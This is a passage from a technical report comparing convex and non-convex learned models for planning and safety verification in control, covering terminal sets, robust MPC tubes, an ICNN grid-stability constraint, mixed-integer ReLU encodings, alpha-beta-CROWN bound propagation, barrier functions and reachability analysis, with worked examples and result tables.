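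Sometimes the plan changes the distribution. A human driver may react differently to a sudden lane change than to a gradual one, so recordings of gradual changes don't show how drivers will react to a planner that chooses sudden ones. A partial solution is to deploy the planner cautiously, record new data under its own plans and recompute the bound. But the new bound covers later plans only if those plans don't change the drivers' behaviour again.

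### Making sure that the next problem has a solution

Even a perfect model was not enough to establish claim 4 for the planner in the first section. At 8 pm the bedroom was at 24.8 °C, and full cooling lowers the temperature by only half a degree per hour, so the room could no longer reach 23 °C by 10 pm.

Requiring every plan to end in a terminal set, as with the terminal costs described earlier, prevents this. In the bedroom, the set changes from hour to hour, and enough cooling always brings the temperature from one hour's set into the next. With h hours left until 10 pm, the set contains temperatures up to 23 + 0.5h °C, capped at 25 °C. From 10 pm on, it contains temperatures up to 23 °C.

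At 6 pm, a planner with a two-hour horizon must therefore end its plan at 24 °C or below. If it finds such a plan, then at 7 pm it can drop the hour that has passed and add an hour of full cooling at the end, which brings the room to 23.5 °C or below by 9 pm, inside the next terminal set. This extended plan may not be optimal, but it shows that a solution exists. The same argument applies at every later hour of the night, so the planner is recursively feasible.

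The argument assumes that the room follows the forecast exactly. Now suppose the temperature can rise by up to 0.1 °C per hour more than forecast. A robust tube keeps some cooling in reserve:

1. The plan uses at most 0.4 °C of cooling per hour instead of 0.5.
2. If the room is warmer than planned, a second controller adds that much extra cooling in the next hour.
3. The plan keeps to limits of 24.9 °C by day and 22.9 °C at night, and its terminal set is 22.9 + 0.4h.

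The second controller removes each hour's excess during the following hour, so the room is never more than 0.1 °C warmer than planned. The next problem starts from the planned temperature instead of the measured one, so the extended plan works as before. At 8 pm the planned temperature is at most 23.7 °C and the room is at most 23.8 °C. By 10 pm the room is at most 23 °C, even in the worst case.

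The bound of 0.1 °C has to cover the weather, the occupants and every error of the learned model, so claim 4 needs the same kind of error bound as claim 3. A bound that holds with 95% probability each hour isn't enough, because if the hourly errors are independent, it has only a 29% chance of holding for a whole day. Convexity can make tubes easier to compute, as with the difference-of-convex models described earlier, but it can't provide the error bound.

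For linear dynamics and convex limits, recorded data can provide a terminal set without a network. The set is the convex hull of all states from past runs that met the limits and ended at rest. From each recorded state, the recorded control led to another recorded state, so by the corner argument for invariant sets, the system can stay in the hull forever. *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2025) applies scenario optimisation to safe sets for systems whose equations are unknown. A probabilistic bound is weaker for this purpose than for a single plan, because leaving the set once during a long run is enough to break the guarantee.

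Zieglmeier and colleagues avoid terminal sets because the available constructions need a bound on the noise. Their planner always has a solution because it can widen its limits by an amount h, at a penalty proportional to h. The probabilistic guarantee applies to the widened limits. If the penalty is large enough, h is zero whenever the original limits can be met. The apartment's quadratic penalty doesn't have this property. Suppose holding the limit takes 0.5 units of cooling, and each unit below that causes 1 °C of overshoot. Minimising u² + 100ε², where u is the cooling and ε is the overshoot, gives u = 0.495 and ε = 0.005 °C, even though the overshoot could be avoided. With a linear penalty of more than 1 per degree, the planner would hold the limit exactly.

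### A stability limit in a power grid

Xu and colleagues used an ICNN as a safety constraint in power-grid scheduling. Their planner decides which conventional generators run in each of the next 24 hours. Solar plants connect to the grid through inverters, which can lose synchronisation when the grid is weak. The generalised short-circuit ratio measures the grid's strength at the inverters, and the grid counts as stable if the ratio is at least 2.5.

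Xu and colleagues generated training data by solving the scheduling problem without a stability constraint for every hour of a year and labelling each operating point with the formula. They then searched for the closest points with the opposite label, which gave 78,840 samples concentrated near the boundary. The network has two hidden layers, of 50 and 20 units, and classifies a point as stable when its output is at most 0.

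To handle errors, they sampled densely near the boundary, raised the critical ratio slightly when labelling the data, and set the planner's threshold slightly below 0. All three measures should reduce the number of unstable schedules that pass, but none has a proven error bound.

For validation, they scheduled ten evenly spaced days on two standard test grids and applied the formula to every hour. They also trained a network with the opposite sign, which makes the *unstable* set convex, and planned with a local method. Costs are in thousands of dollars.

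| Constraint | 14-bus grid: cost | Unstable hours | 118-bus grid: cost | Unstable hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 269.2 | 22.9% | 8,872 | 26.7% |
| ICNN, convex stable set | 277.2 | 0% | 10,371 | 0% |
| ICNN, convex unstable set | 279.5 | 0% | 12,632 | 2.5% |

The convex stable set removed every unstable hour and raised costs by 3% on the small grid and 17% on the large one. On the large grid, the linear-programming form took 30 seconds, while a mixed-integer encoding of the same network took 47. These results are good evidence for claim 3 on those ten days. But even if the days were a random sample, ten successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an unstable hour on up to 26% of days. The days also seem to come from the same year as the training data.

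Because the formula is known, an operator could run a stronger check by computing the ratio for all 24 hours of each finished schedule. If any hour fails, the operator could raise the margin and solve again. Passing the check would show that the schedule meets the formula's limit, even if the network makes errors elsewhere.

The formula also shows that the stable set is convex, at least with voltages fixed at their normal values. The ratio is at least 2.5 exactly when the matrix Y − 2.5P has no negative eigenvalue, which means that vᵀ(Y − 2.5P)v ≥ 0 for every vector v. Y describes the grid's connections and depends linearly on which generators run, and P has the inverters' power on its diagonal. For each v, the inequality is therefore linear in the planner's decisions, and any set defined by linear inequalities is convex. This would explain why the network with a convex stable set did so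 well, while the one with a convex unstable set reached only about 90% accuracy on the large grid.

So algebra, rather than the network's accuracy, justifies the convexity assumption here. A planner could use the same algebra to impose the exact condition without a network, although optimising over matrices with on/off decisions could take much longer. Either way, the guarantee would cover only what the formula covers. Xu and colleagues didn't test the schedules on a real grid or in a simulation of the grid's behaviour over time.

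## Do non-convex learned models lack these guarantees?

An error bound, a random sample or an invariant set can link a non-convex network to the real system almost as well as it can a convex one. Exact methods can also produce globally optimal plans and checkable proofs about the learned problem for ordinary non-convex networks. However, the worst-case computing time of these methods grows exponentially, and it is hard to predict how long a particular problem will take.

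### One switch for each undecided unit

A ReLU unit computes z = max(a, 0). Suppose its input a always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. A mixed-integer program describes the unit exactly by adding a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

- z ≥ a and z ≥ 0,
- z ≤ uδ,
- z ≤ a − l(1 − δ).

With δ = 1, the last inequality becomes z ≤ a, so z = a. With δ = 0, the second line forces z = 0. Only units whose input can change sign within the limits need a δ, because the others are always on or always off.

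The post on the track, which no convex constraint could describe, needs one such unit. A network can represent the requirement to stay at least 0.5 from the post as

ĉ(x) = 0.5 + x − 2·ReLU(x) ≤ 0,

which is the same as 0.5 − |x| ≤ 0. Suppose the planner wants a position between −1 and 1 as close as possible to 0.1. With δ = 0, the robot is on the left and the constraint becomes x ≤ −0.5, so the best position is −0.5, at a distance of 0.6. With δ = 1, the constraint becomes x ≥ 0.5 and the best distance is 0.4. The global optimum is therefore 0.5. A downhill search that starts at −0.8 would stop at −0.5.

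A mixed-integer solver uses branch and bound, splitting on the switches instead of the inputs, and usually doesn't need to try every combination of switches. It first lets δ take fractional values, which gives a linear program. Here δ = 0.5 permits x = 0.1 with z = 0.3, so the first lower bound on the distance is 0. The solver then fixes δ at 0 and at 1 and solves both linear programs.

The same search can prove that no plan exists. If the required distance were 1.2, one branch would need x ≤ −1.2 and the other x ≥ 1.2, and both contradict the limits of the track. Each contradiction has its own multipliers, as in Farkas' lemma, so a third party can check the proof branch by branch. A convex problem needs only one set of multipliers, but a non-convex problem can need a set for each branch, and 50 undecided units can produce about 10¹⁵ branches, one for each combination of switches.

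The encoding also handles the cases that made convex planning difficult. Lower limits, equalities and rewards for a high output need no special treatment, and a planner can feed forecasts back into the network without restricting the signs of its weights. However, each time step adds another copy of the network and its switches.

Solve times in practice vary widely in how close they come to the worst case. In the tests by Liu and colleagues described earlier, mixed-integer solvers took from 0.13 seconds to more than an hour with ordinary networks.

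### Bounding a network with straight lines

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* attributes the poor scaling of such solvers partly to their limited use of graphics processors (GPUs). The tool it describes, α,β-CROWN, replaces each curved or kinked operation with straight lines above and below it. This is called bound propagation, and a network with one unit is enough to show how it works. Let

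ĉ(x) = x − 2·ReLU(x) − 0.3,

and suppose an engineer wants to prove that ĉ is negative for every x from −1 to 1.

1. Bound the unit's input. Here it is x itself, which runs from −1 to 1, so the unit is undecided.
2. Enclose the unit between two lines. The upper one joins the ReLU's values at the two ends, which gives (x + 1)/2. The lower one is αx, for any α from 0 to 1.
3. Substitute a line for the unit. Its weight is −2, so an upper bound on ĉ needs the lower line: ĉ(x) ≤ x − 2αx − 0.3.
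4. Find the largest value of this bound. With α = 0 it is 0.7, at x = 1, so the check is inconclusive.
5. Split the interval at 0 and repeat. On the left half the unit outputs 0 and ĉ(x) = x − 0.3. On the right half it outputs x and ĉ(x) = −x − 0.3. Both are at most −0.3, which completes the proof.

Choosing α = 0.5 in step 3 would have given the bound −0.3 immediately. The "α" in the tool's name refers to the search for good slopes like this one. In a larger network, even the best slopes may leave the bound too loose, so splitting is still necessary.

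For a deep network, the calculation starts at the output and works backwards. At each layer, the sign of a unit's coefficient determines whether the unit is replaced by the line that bounds it from above or the one that bounds it from below. This gives one affine bound on the whole network, and the signs of its coefficients show which corner of a box gives the bound's extreme value. A pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. The bounds on each unit's input come from applying the same procedure to the earlier layers.

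The full tool first uses gradient steps to search for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries to verify the whole region in a single pass. If that is inconclusive, it splits the region into smaller boxes. It can split a box along its longest side or the side that most affects the current bound, and it can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a GPU. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

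The mixed-integer encoding handles only functions made of flat pieces, but this method also handles products, sines and smooth activations, so an engineer can check a network together with the equations of the system it controls. However, halving a box along each of n inputs produces 2ⁿ smaller boxes. The number of corners in the convex check grows at the same rate, but the non-convex check may need several rounds of halving. The tool can also split on the state of individual units, as a mixed-integer solver does.

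A small change turns the method into a global optimiser. For each box of possible controls, bound propagation gives a lower bound on the cost, and a gradient search gives an actual plan. If the optimiser stops early, the lowest bound and the cost of the best plan still give a proven optimality gap, as the dual does for a convex model. The tutorial sets out this procedure for MPC but gives no solve times for planning, so it is much stronger evidence that global planning is possible than that it is fast.

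### Proving that a closed loop stays in a set

Verifying that a Lyapunov function V falls, or that a barrier holds, is a region check, and α,β-CROWN works on boxes. The sets that matter for stability are sublevel sets of V, which usually aren't boxes. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* resolves the mismatch with an "or". Let g(x) be the next state under the controller. For every x in a surrounding box, the tool proves that

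- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x is outside the set of interest, or
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is still in the box.

If V is also positive everywhere except at the target, every state in the box with V(x) < ρ belongs to the region of attraction. Requiring V to decrease throughout the box would be simpler, but that condition can fail in the corners even when it holds wherever V(x) < ρ.

A version of this condition also covers disturbances. Suppose they can add at most ν to V in a step, so that the next value is at most (1 − κ)V(x) + ν. If ν is at most κρ, a state that starts in the set where V(x) ≤ ρ stays there. With κ = 0.1 and ρ = 1, for example, disturbances can add up to 0.1 to V in each step without pushing the state out of the set. Claims 4 and 5 need this kind of invariance, and the proof doesn't require V, the controller or the dynamics to be convex. The proof does require a true limit on the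 disturbances, along with either equations for the dynamics or a model with a known error bound.

Engineers can also train a network to be easy to verify. In certified training, the loss function includes the verifier's bound, so training improves that bound. For a two-dimensional quadrotor model, the tutorial reports that a controller trained this way took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples. An ICNN makes planning easier by restricting what the network can represent, while certified training favours networks that suit the solver but still allows them to be non-convex.

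### Barrier functions around obstacles

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, applied bound propagation to barrier functions in continuous time. Here the condition involves the network's slope multiplied by the system's velocity, and both vary with the state. If two quantities p and q are never below p₀ and q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) ≥ 0, which rearranges to

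pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀.

The right-hand side is linear in p and q, so the verifier can use it in place of the product. To bound the dynamics, it uses a linear approximation plus a proven limit on the approximation's error. It divides the states into triangles (or their equivalents in higher dimensions). If the bounds are inconclusive for a triangle, it splits that triangle by cutting across its longest side.

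Vertovec and colleagues compared their method with dReal, a general solver for nonlinear inequalities, on the same networks. The task was to prove that a trained network is a valid barrier function. The test systems include three with two states and one with four, a cart that balances a pole.

| Units in each hidden layer | Time with bound propagation | Regions examined | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
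| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25 s | 25,446 | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | not applicable |

Bound propagation completed all six proofs and was more than 300 times faster where both methods finished. The machine had a single GPU with 6 GB of memory. The number of regions affected the running time more than the size of the network did. A network with 512 hidden units took less than two and a half minutes, while one with 128 hidden units needed three million regions and took 36 minutes.

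These networks handle safe sets that a convex constraint can't. One system moves in a rectangle and must avoid a disc of radius 0.3 inside it, so its safe set has a hole. In another, the unsafe region is a parabola-shaped area on one side.

The conditions that Vertovec and colleagues check to certify that the system can avoid the disc don't cover the outer edge of the rectangle. In this system, the second state, x₂, changes at the rate −x₂² + u₂, where u₂ is at most 0.5. Once x₂ is below about −0.71, it keeps falling whatever the controller does, and the system leaves the rectangle. If the barrier function classifies such a state as safe, the proof shows only that the system can avoid the disc while it remains in the rectangle. Also checking that the system can always stay inside the rectangle would remove this limitation. The tutorial includes such a check for continuous-time Lyapunov functions.

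### Checking a controller that misjudges its position

Another approach directly computes which starting states can lead to a collision. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies it to controllers that act on an imperfect estimate of the state. The calculation starts from the collision states on a grid and works backwards in time, adding at each step the states from which the worst permitted errors could lead to a collision. Any state that is never added is safe for the chosen length of time.

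For each grid state, α,β-CROWN bounds the actions that a network controller could output if its position estimate is off by up to a stated amount. The calculation then assumes that the worst action within these bounds occurs. Loose bounds make the dangerous set too large, but they don't cause an unsafe state to be labeled safe.

In one test, a simulated rover drove at 1 metre per second towards an obstacle of radius 1 metre. Its state was two coordinates and a heading, and its controller was a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 128 units. The rover's position estimate could be off by 0.5 metres in each direction and its heading by 0.1 radians. For the next 2.5 seconds, the new method classed about 9% of the states as dangerous. NNV 2.0, an established verifier that pushes sets of states through the network and the dynamics, classed about 29% as dangerous, because its errors build up from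 step to step. The new method took about 27 seconds on one GPU, and NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores.

Lin and colleagues also verified a planner whose actions were stored in a table. They looked up every action that an estimation error could trigger, so they needed neither convexity nor a proof that any action was optimal. For comparison, they simulated 10,000 trajectories with random errors from each grid state. The simulations missed many states from which the worst errors caused a collision. Their results had settled after a tenth of the runs, so more runs would probably have missed those states too.

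The grid is the main obstacle to larger systems. With 100 points along each axis, a system with three state variables needs a million grid points, and one with six needs a trillion. The grid solution is also an approximation, so the guarantee depends on both the error bounds and the grid being fine enough.

Those bounds are assumptions about the real system, as they are for convex models. In a second study, a vision network estimated an aircraft's position on a runway. Lin and colleagues proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway for 20 seconds if the estimation errors stayed within certain limits. Those limits covered up to 99.68% of the errors on test images, and the proof does not apply to errors outside them.

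### A barrier learned from measurements

The verifications so far used known equations for the system. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) instead uses recorded transitions and an assumed limit on how quickly the dynamics vary. Its barrier W, like c in this report, is at most 0 on the safe set.

The recorded states are the corners of a mesh of triangles, and W is affine on each triangle. Such a function is equivalent to a ReLU network, and it can be non-convex. At every corner x, with next state x⁺, the barrier has to satisfy

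W(x⁺) − γW(x) + bLr < 0.

Here r is the length of the triangle's longest side, L is an upper bound on the factor by which one step multiplies the distance between two states, b is the steepest slope of W, and γ is a non-negative number chosen for each triangle.

The last term extends the guarantee to unrecorded states. For any point in the triangle, the next state lies within Lr of each corner's next state, so W at the point's next state is at most bLr higher than at any corner's next state. Averaging the corner conditions with the point's weights then shows that W at its next state is below γ times W at the point. If the point is safe, its next state is therefore safe too. Provided that L is correct, a finite set of measurements proves this for every state in the mesh, with certainty rather than only with some probability.

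Because of the margin, the method can't certify a safe set whose boundary states stay on the boundary. In a nonlinear example, the measurements were 0.02 apart and L was 4.05, so bLr was about 0.11b. A state on the boundary of the safe set therefore had to move at least 0.11 into its interior in one step.

Finding W and γ together is a non-convex problem because the condition multiplies them, so Strong and colleagues solve a series of convex problems instead. Each one replaces the product of the changes in γ and W with an upper bound, so any solution also meets the original condition. The series converges only to a local minimum, but the safety proof doesn't need a global one, because every result that satisfies the conditions is a valid barrier. A poor local minimum only makes the safe set smaller, or possibly empty.

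The experiments used simulated systems with two state variables and between 441 and 10,201 recorded states. One round of optimisation took between 1 and 110 seconds. For the nonlinear system, the method needed 12 rounds to find a valid barrier and 66 more to enlarge the safe set. The final safe set was larger than the one from a simple quadratic Lyapunov function. Standard methods for building the mesh become difficult beyond about six dimensions, though newer ones reach 17.

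### A known minimum without convexity

Some non-convex models have a global minimum that a planner can find without search. Global optimization networks are built for this purpose. They pass the input through an invertible function F, then through a function h with a single, known optimum y*. The optimum of h(F(x)) is the one input that F maps to y*, so a planner can compute it just by inverting F. The PLNets described earlier have the same form, with squared distance as h.

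For example, let F(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂ + x₁²) and h(y₁, y₂) = 0.1y₁² + (y₂ − 1)². F is invertible because subtracting y₁² from y₂ recovers x₂, and h has its minimum at (0, 1). The combined function,

0.1x₁² + (x₂ + x₁² − 1)²,

therefore has its global minimum at (0, 1). It isn't convex, since it is 0.1 at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) but 1 halfway between them.

Constraints remove this advantage. If the planner also requires x₂ ≤ 0, the known minimum is excluded, and the best permitted points are near (−0.97, 0) and (0.97, 0). Adding a small term such as 0.05x₁ to the objective makes the left point better, but a downhill search that starts on the right still stops on the right. Summing the objectives of several time steps also generally produces a function without the required form. An engineer could use such a model directly to choose a machine's settings if there were no other limits, but a planner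 with learned safety constraints usually can't. A convex problem, by contrast, stays convex when convex objectives are summed or convex constraints are added.

### Convex models, complete solvers and local solvers

The table compares a convex model with a non-convex model used with two kinds of solver. A complete solver, such as a mixed-integer solver or α,β-CROWN with splitting, runs until it has a proof. A local solver starts from one plan and repeatedly adjusts it to lower the objective. The labels show whether a theorem or experiments support each entry.

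| | Convex model | Non-convex model, complete solver | Non-convex model, local solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global optimum | Yes, if the whole planning problem is convex (theorem) | Yes, within a tolerance, if the search finishes (theorem) | Not guaranteed (theorem) |
| Proof that no plan exists | Yes, and short (theorem) | Yes, but possibly exponentially long (theorem) | No (theorem) |
| Check of a whole region | Exact, using 2ⁿ corners for a box with n inputs (theorem) | Possible by splitting (theorem); completed for systems with two to four states (experiment) | Can find an unsafe state but can't rule one out (theorem) |
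| Growth of cost | Polynomial in network size for planning, exponential in inputs for checking a box (theorem) | Exponential in the worst case (theorem), often much less (experiment) | Low per step, but the number of starts needed is unknown (experiment) |
| Fit to non-convex systems | Limited by an error that no amount of data removes (theorem) | Any continuous function on a bounded region, given enough units (theorem) | Any continuous function on a bounded region, given enough units (theorem) |
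| Real-time use | Often fast enough (experiment) | Unpredictable (experiment) | Often fast, but sensitive to the starting plan (experiment) |

The advantages in the convex column depend on the condition in its first entry. If a lower limit or an equality breaks that condition, as in the wine problem, the planner needs a complete solver for the convex network too. The verifier in Ledesma Martin and Pauli's comparison of Lyapunov functions also treated the ICNNs as non-convex.

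The real-time entries have the weakest support because they come from different machines, solvers and problems, and few studies ran a convex planner and a complete solver on the same task. Liu and colleagues did, and their mixed-integer solve times for ordinary networks varied so much that a controller acting every minute couldn't rely on the solver to finish in time. The controller could still use the best plan found so far, if there is one.

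Another option is to finish the difficult proof before operation begins. The rover's controller is a network that maps the estimated state directly to an action, so it solves no optimisation problem while driving. Its 27-second verification happens only once, so even the 36-minute barrier proof would be acceptable. But each proof covers one controller, one set of obstacles and one error bound. If an obstacle moves, the engineer has to run the verification again, whereas a planner can add the new constraint to its next optimisation problem.
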